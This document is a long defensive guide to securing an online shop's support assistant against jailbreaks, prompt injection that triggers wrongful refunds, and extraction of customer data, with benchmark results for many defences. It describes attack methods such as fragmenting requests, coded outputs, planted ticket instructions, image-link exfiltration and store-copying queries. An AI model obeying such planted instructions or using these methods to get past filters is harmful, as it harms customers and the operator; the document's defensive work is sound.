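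Rewording a request to get it past a filter can also remove its harmful meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to get past their filters and gave them to a model with no safety training or filter. Only about 16% produced a harmful answer. The researchers think the testers had changed the questions so much that most no longer asked for anything dangerous. Counting every unblocked message as a jailbreak would therefore exaggerate the threat considerably.

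### One answer or a reliable method

Sharma and colleagues focus mainly on what they call a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that works on the vast majority of requests in a subject area and yields detailed answers. They reason from the case of a non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon. This person needs specific help with each of many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an attack that works only occasionally is of little use to them.

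The researchers illustrate this with a process of *N* steps. They give the attacker a 60% chance at each step because their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If the steps were independent and partial answers worthless, an attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get them all with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker may already know some of them, so the figure only shows how quickly the chance of success falls as the number of steps grows.

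Xu and colleagues measure an attack's reliability by generating ten prompts for the same forbidden question and taking the standard deviation of the results, which can't exceed 0.5. The attack with the highest average success rate in their study, 66.6%, was also the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A low standard deviation is alarming only if the success rate is high, since it is also zero for an attack that always fails.

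The shop needs both standards. If the assistant tells a customer that they would win a lawsuit, a single success counts, because it does harm if the customer acts on the answer or posts a screenshot. Someone who wants phishing emails needs the assistant to comply repeatedly, so for that goal the shop should measure the share of a varied list of requests that one method gets the assistant to fulfil.

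### Checking the request

An input classifier reads the customer's message. If it finishes before the model starts, the model never runs on blocked messages, but every honest customer has to wait for the classifier. Running it alongside the model shortens the wait but wastes the tokens generated for messages it later blocks.

DoubtProbe runs alongside the protected model and needs no access to its internals, so an operator could build it. It breaks the message into labelled blocks of content, rebuilds the message from those blocks alone, and compares the result with the original. When an attacker has scattered a request across fragments of code, some of the request tends to drop out of the blocks. Messages with the same blocks get the same reconstruction, even if their purposes differ, so rebuilding can't restore what was lost, and the mismatch with the original signals a possible attack.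 A separate check assesses the intent of the original message, and DoubtProbe blocks the message if it fails either check.

Yin and colleagues compared it with other defences on one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B. SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of the prompt and combines the results. Llama Guard is Meta's family of classifier models. SelfDefend uses a second model to examine the request, and Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness.

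| Defence | Attack success rate | False-block rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | none |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 96.4% | 1,307% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 59.1% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 5.3% | 50% |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 5.4% | 18% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 1.9% | 5% |

SmoothLLM's attack success rate looks excellent on its own, but not alongside the next column. Llama Guard 2's false blocks are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that a Llama Guard model caused little or no loss of accuracy on harmless maths and logic tasks, whereas Yin and colleagues report that version 2 blocked 71% of ordinary instructions. Differences in version and task may explain some of this gap, but the shop would have to measure the false-block rate on its own customers' messages before trusting either result.

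DoubtProbe's 3.3% attack success rate is an average over nine collections of attacks. Most of it comes from role-play prompts, which ask the model to act as a character without rules and succeeded 24.9% of the time. These prompts are fluent and hide nothing in their structure, so rebuilding leaves them intact. Some of the 0% results on other collections are little evidence that DoubtProbe works, since one collection of 100 handwritten jailbreaks had already failed against the unprotected model. Attackers who adjusted their prompts to DoubtProbe's responses succeeded 4 to 22% of the time, depending on the method.

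The 5% delay comes from a small test, with five harmless and five harmful prompts, each run three times on a server that handled one request at a time. Running the checks in parallel hides their delay, but the operator still pays for four extra steps by a large model. And because DoubtProbe withholds the whole answer until it reaches a verdict, the customer may wait more than 5% longer for the first text to appear.

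### Checking the answer

An output classifier reads the model's answer, so it can catch forbidden content even if the request looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues paired one with an input classifier to protect Anthropic's Claude models. On the testers' prompts described above, about 14% of attacks succeeded against safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

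The researchers trained the classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each kind, and the researchers produced more by translating these, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The permitted list reduces false blocks because it teaches the classifier where the forbidden subject ends. The shop could use the same method, listing "explains the returns policy" as permitted and "predicts the outcome of a lawsuit" as forbidden.

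The first version was far too strict to deploy because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, though none of its testers found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing. A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, let through less than 5% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 86% with safety training alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

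Two classes of attack beat this pair of classifiers. Reconstruction attacks split the request into harmless-looking fragments that the model reassembles, which gets them past the input classifier. Output obfuscation makes the model answer in code words or metaphors that mean nothing without the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost half as much again to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only what looks suspicious. The average cost per exchange is then

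*c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Their first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10%, which brings the total to 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. A false alarm in the first stage costs a little computing instead of a refused customer, so the operator can set that stage to be suspicious.

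The final version replaces the first stage with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. In one worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only the provider can use the probe, but the shop could copy the exchange classifier and the two-stage arrangement, which need only text.

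| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million test messages | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The fall in cost is convincing, but the gains in robustness are less certain because the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries respectively. Anthropic's staff both built and tested the systems. They note that experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

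The refusal rates won't carry over to the shop. Anthropic's classifiers detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask a chat service about. Shop customers routinely ask questions close to legal advice, such as what rights they have if a kettle fails after 13 months. Sharma and colleagues saw the same effect in their own field, where false blocks rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

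If the shop streams its answers, the check has to work on unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will turn out harmful, and stops the stream at the first token *t* where

p( harmful | tokens 1 to *t* ) > θ

Lowering the threshold θ stops dangerous answers sooner but also cuts off more legitimate ones. The shop might hold back the latest few dozen tokens until the classifier has checked them, which delays the answer only briefly. The software around the classifier also needs testing. In one case, a fault released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made it look as though a tester had found a universal jailbreak.

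A dangerous answer can have the same opening paragraph as a harmless one, so a classifier trained to label every token of the dangerous answer as harmful becomes unsure about the opening they share. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by giving little weight in training to tokens that the probe rates as harmless. They also average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

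### Following conversations and accounts

Attacks spread over several messages are harder to stop. Xu and colleagues express a defence's effect as the relative fall in attack success,

(α − α_d) / α

where α is the success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. The best defence they tested, Hidden State Guard, scored at least 96% against 11 of the 13 attacks on both models they tried. Against an attack that builds up over several turns it managed 32% on one model and 46% on the other, and Llama Guard managed 21% and 52%. Most safety training uses short, single exchanges, which may be why long conversations cause trouble for the model as well.

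A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect the drift, but it has to process more text. If every turn is equally long and the classifier starts from the beginning each time, it processes 55 turns' worth of text over a ten-turn conversation instead of ten. Caching earlier computation avoids much of this repetition. A longer history can also cause false blocks, because one doubtful remark remains in the classifier's input for the rest of the conversation. The classifier still misses an attacker who asks for each part in a new conversation.

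The shop's logs record which account sent each message, so the shop can link those conversations. Acting against accounts does not delay answers, and it makes repeated attempts harder. It does little against someone who opens new accounts freely or succeeds on the first try.

Wrongly suspending a customer does more harm than wrongly refusing a message, so the shop shouldn't suspend anyone over a single alarm. False alarms add up over many messages, just as an attacker's attempts do. At DoubtProbe's false-block rate of 1.9%, an honest customer who sends 50 messages has a 62% chance of triggering at least one. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is 2.5%. False alarms also cluster, because a customer who buys drain cleaner will keep asking about drain cleaner. The shop could slow an account down after several alarms on different subjects, and have a staff member read the conversations before closing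 it.

### Content that is available elsewhere

Much of the content these controls block is available elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with no security layer, and the web covers many forbidden subjects. Refusing an answer that an attacker can get elsewhere in five minutes protects nobody and inconveniences honest customers.

Events in the summer of 2026 lend this objection some weight. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which led to US export controls. Anthropic withdrew the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the bypassed model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. The investigation then showed that many less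 capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but now flags more harmless programming requests. The company says that the answers still getting through rely on public information or give an attacker no meaningful help (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*), though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

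The usual reply to the objection is that a jailbreak does harm to the extent that it gives the attacker something better than they already had. Write *H* for what an attacker can accomplish with a given source. Then

added harm = *H*(jailbroken model) − *H*(best source available anyway)

or zero if the difference is negative. For the answers in Amazon's report the difference was close to zero. That doesn't settle what the same bypass could have extracted on harder tasks. Without its safeguards, Understanding AI explains, Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. On tasks that only such a model can do, the difference could be large. It will shrink as freely available models improve, so any estimate of it needs a date.

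The first term is also smaller than the model's full ability, because disguising a request makes the model's answers worse. The attack that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on the science questions to 32.3% would have helped its user less than an unprotected model that could answer half of them.

At the shop, an attacker who wants help with weapons could rent the same model from the provider, so going through the support assistant gains them little beyond avoiding the fee and hiding behind the shop's account. Preventing that harm therefore depends mostly on the provider's own safeguards, and the shop's classifiers mainly protect its contract with the provider. The shop's own rules still matter when the content they forbid is available elsewhere. Legal advice is easy to find on the web, but a customer who gets it from the assistant may hold the shop to it.

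## Goal two: making the model act for the attacker (instruction hijacking)

The shop has one more place to stop a wrongful refund than a forbidden answer, which does its harm when someone reads it. A refund does its harm when the money moves, so the shop can also block it after the model requests it and before the software carries it out.

Instruction hijacking through tools succeeds when a tool with side effects runs, or runs with arguments the attacker chose, without authorisation from either the customer or the shop. The shop authorises actions through its rules, and a customer can authorise only what those rules let them request. Suppose a customer asks only about delivery, but an injected instruction triggers a refund for their order to their own card. The amount and payee are correct, but the attack has succeeded because the rules allow refunds on request and the customer did not request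 one.

A call that the refund software declines is only an attempt, but some published success rates count attempts too.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had used its authority for someone who lacked it.

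The support assistant is in the same position. It is allowed to issue refunds, but the author of a support ticket is not. If the refund software checks only that the request came from the assistant, the ticket's author can use the assistant's authority by influencing what it requests. David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the shop, that means asking what a stranger could do with direct access to the refund and email tools.

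### One refund, from planted ticket to payment

The attacker opens an account and submits a ticket about a late parcel. The ticket closely matches a common question and contains an instruction to refund the order under discussion to the attacker's account. Weeks later, another customer asks where order 4417 is. Retrieval puts the ticket into the context beside that customer's order record, and the model proposes refunding $200 for order 4417 to the attacker. The attacker didn't need to know the order number because the model took it from the record.

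| Step | Check that could stop the attack | Information the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The shop saves the ticket | Scan it for instructions, or keep customers' tickets out of the store | The ticket's text and author |
| Retrieval selects the ticket | Retrieve only staff-written passages whenever the refund tool is available | The author of each passage and the list of available tools |
| The model reads the context | Training and warnings about untrusted text | Markers around the ticket |
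| The model proposes the refund | Offer the refund tool only if the customer has asked for a refund | The customer's own messages, apart from retrieved text |
| The call reaches the refund software | Compare the order, amount and payee with the shop's records | The signed-in account, the order's owner, the card that paid, earlier refunds |
| The software prepares the payment | Ask a person to confirm it | The exact order, amount and payee, and the reason for the refund |

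Scanning the ticket and training the model both depend on recognising an instruction in ordinary language, so the attacker can keep trying to get past them by rewording it. The comparison with the shop's records doesn't use the ticket's text, so rewording can't make the attacker's account match the card that paid for order 4417.

### Why a content filter misses the attack

A filter built to catch jailbreaks checks for forbidden subjects, and "Refund order 4417" isn't one. It is a routine request when it comes from the customer who placed the order, but an attack when it comes from a stranger's ticket. If a filter uses only the words and blocks them with probability *q*, then *q* is both its detection rate and its false-block rate for that sentence. Adjusting the threshold to block more of these attacks would therefore block more of the valid requests too.

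A filter that knows which text came from the document store can do better, since the model should not take instructions from a stored ticket. But many support tickets request refunds, and only some of those requests are addressed to the assistant. David C also warns against blocking known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

Attackers gain from making the injected instruction look ordinary. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares a crude injected demand with one that presents the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. With the second version, GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorised call in 100% of trials, up from 28.3%, and Mistral Large in 45.9%, up from 2.7%. The rate fell in a Spanish-language test of another model, perhaps because of how that model formatted its tool calls.

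### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the permissions its task requires. "Excessive agency", which covers assistants with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The support assistant needs a tool that refunds an order to the card that paid for it, not one that pays any amount to any account. The refund tool has no payee argument, so the planted ticket can't supply one.

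The shop can also withhold whole tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated environment that became the standard benchmark for later defences. Its 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a calendar, cover an office workspace, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a task with an attacker's goal, and a program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker reached that goal. An injection that correctly named the user and the model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. This fell to 7.5% when the model had to choose its tools before reading any untrusted text and could use only those.

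That filter worked mainly because many tasks only required reading data, while the attacker needed to change something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as they would be in a conversation about a refund at the shop. The filter also fails when the result of one call determines which tool is needed next. In a long session, an injected instruction could tell the model to wait until the user asks for something that makes the tool needed for the attack available.

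The timing of the restriction matters too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an agent as secure if it leaks nothing that a reference agent would not, where the reference follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Machine-checked proofs show that this holds if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The proofs assume that each injection is a single call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. If the monitor revokes a tool any later, the model may already have made the injected call. The theorem covers only hijacking that leaks information, but the timing matters for refunds as well.

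At the shop, the application retrieves passages before the model first runs, so nearly every answer starts with an untrusted read. Revoking the refund tool at that point would mean almost never offering it. The shop could instead run two kinds of conversation. General conversations would use the whole document store but have no refund tool. Refund conversations would have the tool but use only staff-written articles and order records stripped of free text such as gift messages. A customer who moves from one to the other would need a fresh context, because earlier answers may repeat text from a ticket.

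### Authorisation outside the model

Restricting which tools a model can use doesn't ensure that each call it makes should be allowed. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents (models that work through a task with tools): LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers choose which tools the model can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's valid account number would also pass that check.

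His remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software between the model and the tools. It refuses a call in any of these cases:

- the tool is not on the operator's list;
- a restricted argument is outside its permitted set;
- the amount is not a finite number between zero and a ceiling;
- the call needs an idempotency key, a marker that prevents the same action from running twice, and has none;
- the check itself produces an error.

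In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default path changed the payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. An early version had let through "NaN" ("not a number") because the check for amounts above the ceiling didn't catch it. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but with so few trials the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Mellafe Zuvic works alone and tested his own software, so the design deserves more confidence than its perfect test results.

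The shop needs a slightly different rule, because ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call and the shop's $200 limit applies to each order. Let *o* be the order, *a* the amount and *u* the signed-in account. The refund software should pay only if

owner(*o*) = *u*, eligible(*o*) = true, and 0 < *a* ≤ min(200, paid(*o*)) − refunded(*o*)

paid(*o*) is the amount the customer paid, and refunded(*o*) is the amount the shop has already returned. Both come from the shop's database, and *u* comes from the login session, never from the model. Two simultaneous calls could both read the same value of refunded(*o*), so the software has to check the limit and record the refund in one step.

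Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, even indirectly. If the assistant could edit the field that determines whether an order is eligible for a refund, an injected instruction could make it change the field and then request the refund.

Rules of this kind can also make an assistant more useful. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a monitor that checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a logic language in which every query gets a definite answer. They translated an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies, such as those on cancellations and refunds, into Datalog rules. Three models handled 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with a simulated customer, four times each. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer,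 though one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. These tests involved no attacks. The monitor blocked the models' own mistakes and returned the reason, so the models could correct them. Its median decision took less than a millisecond.

The shop's formula doesn't check what the customer asked for, so it would still allow a refund of order 4417 to the customer's own card even if the idea came from the ticket.

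### Tracking where data came from

One way to close the gap is to record which data came from untrusted sources and what that data influenced. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual scheme. Each piece of data carries a label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

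where ⊔ gives U if either label is U. Before a tool runs, the monitor checks the labels on the decision to call it and on its arguments. A refund would require a trusted decision. In the example, the model made its decision after reading the ticket, so the decision is untrusted and the monitor refuses the call, however innocent it looks.

The monitor would also refuse an honest customer who asks for a refund after retrieval has brought in somebody's ticket. Palumbo and colleagues measured how much this strictness reduces usefulness. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing which could have influenced which. They used it to enforce two policies on AgentDojo. The stricter one, from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context. Their own policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether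 its target came from an acceptable source.

The table gives averages over five sweeps with GPT-4o, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In every row, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. An attack counts as failed if FORGE blocked all the calls it needed.

| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
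|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The two FORGE policies stop attacks about equally well, but the one that judges individual actions completes nearly twice as many tasks. Its completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no additional defence. The figures come from GPT-4o, an old model, so they are better for comparing defences than for predicting what a current assistant would do.

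The labels are only as reliable as the decisions that first assign them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a stranger's text looks trusted when a customer pastes it in, and that FIDES in its deployed form treats data with a missing label as trusted. The shop's gift messages would be treated as trusted in this way. A monitor also can't observe how the model turned a sentence into an argument, so FORGE treats each of the model's messages as dependent on everything the model was given. This is cautious but blocks some legitimate actions.

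Untrusted text may also stay in an assistant's memory and affect a later request. *SPA* (2026) attaches the restrictions to stored material, so they still apply when a later query uses it. For refunds, the shop can avoid most of these mechanisms by taking every argument it can from its own records.

### Separating planning from reading

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planner model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and cannot call tools. The planner refers to the untrusted text by variable name and never reads the text itself.

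CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops this into a complete system. The planner writes the whole plan as a program before anything untrusted arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call. When the customer asks where order 4417 is, the plan would be to look up the order, retrieve passages, have the quarantined model draft an answer, and display it. The ticket can't add a refund to that plan, but it could still make the answer misleading.

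Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At those ratios, one of the shop's ordinary 2.6-cent runs would cost about 7 cents.

AgentDojo may overstate how well designs that fix the plan in advance perform. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Many of AgentDyn's own 60 tasks, a third of which are about shopping, require this. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, cites a result for CaMeL on AgentDyn in which no attack succeeded and no task was completed with any model tested. It adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. A low attack success rate means little without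 the task completion rate because, as Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure.

Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, build the labels into a programming language for agents, so that every value carries one and the developer can decide where to isolate untrusted text. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. They report that switching the checks on halves CaMeL's usefulness, a much larger loss than the fall from 84% to 77%. Both figures may be right, since the smaller loss is for the whole benchmark and the larger one is for banking only.

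The shop could apply the idea on a small scale. A refund request nearly always needs the same steps, so ordinary code can carry them out in a fixed order and use the model only to understand the request and write the reply.

### Human approval

When software can't establish that a call is authorised, it can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is how many agents already work, because they request permission for most consequential actions, and that comparisons should count those requests. They measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions each:

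TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* interventions) / (all tasks)

An undefended agent that asks about everything may do well when *k* is unlimited and poorly when *k* is zero. On AgentDojo, simple label tracking cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them, cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the person always says yes, so they measure convenience.

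An approval has to apply to a specific action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves an email reply, but the approval permits whatever email is sent next. An injected instruction makes the model send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the real reply is never sent. The same could happen at the shop if pressing "confirm refund" authorised the next refund call. The button should instead approve one order, one amount and one payee, and the refund software should reject anything else.

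Kolluri and colleagues also let a user endorse a piece of untrusted data once instead of approving every action that follows from it. For an email listing ten chores, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who overlooks an instruction hidden in the email approves it along with the rest.

People who approve requests all day get used to approving them. If the shop handles 500 refunds a day and one is fraudulent, a staff member has to approve 499 and still notice the one to reject. The shop should therefore reserve staff approval for unusual refunds. A customer's confirmation closes the gap in the formula, since the customer knows whether they asked for a refund. But the customer may be the attacker, so their confirmation can't replace the check against the shop's records.

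### What a permitted call can still do

FORGE guarantees that actions obey the policy, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and its facts are correct. Palumbo and colleagues state that if the policy permits an unsafe action, the action goes ahead. Suppose the shop's policy lets the assistant email any address that appears on an order. An attacker could buy a cheap gift, enter a stranger's address as the recipient's, and have the assistant email that stranger in the shop's name without breaking the policy.

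A call to a permitted tool can also contain a harmful argument that no rule covers. An email about order 4417 may go to the right customer but contain a link to the fake warranty site. The body is harder to check than the recipient because it is free text. The shop could limit emails to templates filled in from its records, though the messages would be less helpful. An injected instruction might also make the model use permitted tools to leak data or keep running at the shop's expense, and those attacks need separate defences.

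Checks on tools do not control the text that the customer reads in the chat window. Once blocked calls were excluded, the attacks that still succeeded against FORGE on AgentDojo targeted this text. CaMeL's stated aims exclude such attacks.

### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI has also called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

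They also cite evidence that defences within the model or its input fail when attackers persist. Researchers who adapted their attacks to twelve published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attack success was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some cases apparently resist repeated attempts.

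Training has nevertheless made a difference. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task. Mellafe Zuvic reports 2026 tests in which 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised call in 18.9% of trials on average, compared with 60.3% for 12 cheaper models. The 2024 and 2026 tests differ, and both the flagship and cheaper groups include models with high rates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably separates instructions from data.

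The case for guarantees by design doesn't depend on the answer. Kolluri and colleagues argue that if the labels and policies are correct, untrusted data can't cause a consequential action, even when the model is completely fooled. David C also prefers safeguards that don't rely on a model, and cites CaMeL as an early example. Both sides therefore accept that models will be fooled, but they disagree about how much a designer can guarantee about the whole system.

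There is still little evidence that those promises hold under determined attack. Narisetty and colleagues, who build security tools themselves, tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes and updates. They tailored an attack to persuade that model to loosen the rules. With a small open-weight model as the agent, the average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. The tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. They suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to obey it, so the attack may have been weak. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

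The hardest cases are tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it proposes to a calendar. Narisetty and colleagues know of no principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure. Refunds at the shop are easier, because the customer's request and the order database contain all the information needed for the decision. If the shop later let the assistant change delivery dates whenever a supplier requested it by email, a stranger's text would have to trigger the action, and checking who owns the order could not distinguish a genuine request from a planted one.

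## Goal three: extracting data from the session and the document store

Disclosure is harder to undo than a wrongful refund, because the shop can often recover the money but can't take back an address that a stranger has read. It is also harder to check for. The refund software only has to compare a few values with the order database, whereas an answer in ordinary language can reveal the same fact in many wordings. Much of the defence therefore depends on limiting what the model can read and where its output can go.

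### Kinds of data

The assistant can reach several kinds of data, and the shop can't protect all of them.

| Data | Who is harmed by disclosure | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop, slightly, unless they contain passwords or keys | Keeping secrets out of them |
| The current customer's orders and messages | That customer, if anyone else receives them | Limits on where the assistant can send data |
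| Other customers' orders and tickets | Those customers | Permission checks before the model reads anything |
| Memory of earlier conversations | The customer who took part in them | Storing each memory under one account |
| The model's training data | The people and companies it describes | The provider's choice of data and its training |

The security layer can do little to prevent the extraction of training data. A model may have memorised passages from that data, and anyone who buys access to the model can try to extract them without going through the shop's service. If the shop trained a model on its own tickets, it would expose them to the same risk, because every customer's question would go to the same weights and no permission check could separate one ticket from another inside them.

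Disclosure means that information reaches someone who isn't permitted to have it, in any form. Suppose a customer at 12 Mill Lane wrote in a ticket that she would be away in August and wanted her kettle left with a neighbour. The assistant discloses this if it quotes the ticket to a stranger, or if it mentions that someone in Mill Lane will be on holiday in August. A refusal can also disclose information. If the assistant says "I can't discuss that" about number 12 but "I have no record of that" about number 14, the stranger learns which house has a ticket.

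### Two attackers and four exits

An attacker with an account can ask the assistant about other customers and read the answers. An outsider who plants text in a review never sees the answer it affects, because the assistant shows it to another customer. The planted text therefore has to make the assistant send that customer's data somewhere the outsider can collect it.

Data can leave in the text of an answer, in the arguments of a tool call, in a web address that the customer's browser opens, or through the time a response takes. A browser automatically fetches the images on a page when it displays the page, so if an image's address contains a customer's phone number, the server that hosts the image receives the number.

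When an account holder asks for someone else's ticket, the shop can prevent the disclosure by checking whether the account holder may read it. If planted text causes the model to send a customer's address to an attacker, the same check passes because the customer is entitled to read their own address. The shop must instead check where the address is being sent.

### Copying the document store

An account holder can copy the store a few passages at a time. Each query has to steer retrieval towards passages the attacker hasn't seen and get the model to reproduce them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks on four collections: medical consultations, company emails, the text of Harry Potter and an encyclopaedia of Pokémon.

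Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system returns the passages whose lists are closest to that of the question. Qi and colleagues measure how well an attack explores the store by its yield,

yield = (different target passages retrieved) / (all passages retrieved, including repeats)

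The table gives the average yield over the four collections. The threshold defence returns a passage only if it is similar enough to the question.

| Attack | How it builds its queries | Yield, no defence | Yield with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandToken | Random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| RandEmb | Strings matched to random points in the embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
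| DGEA | Strings matched to points far from anything already copied | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | New subjects, alternating with guesses at the text around a copied passage | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Natural questions about subjects that have given new answers | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA has the highest yield without a defence, but it works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target. IKEA and CopyBreak don't need that, so they are the more realistic threat to a shop that doesn't disclose its embedding model. IKEA's yield rises when the threshold is applied, but this doesn't mean that IKEA copied more of the store. The yield probably rises because the defence returns fewer passages, which makes the denominator smaller.

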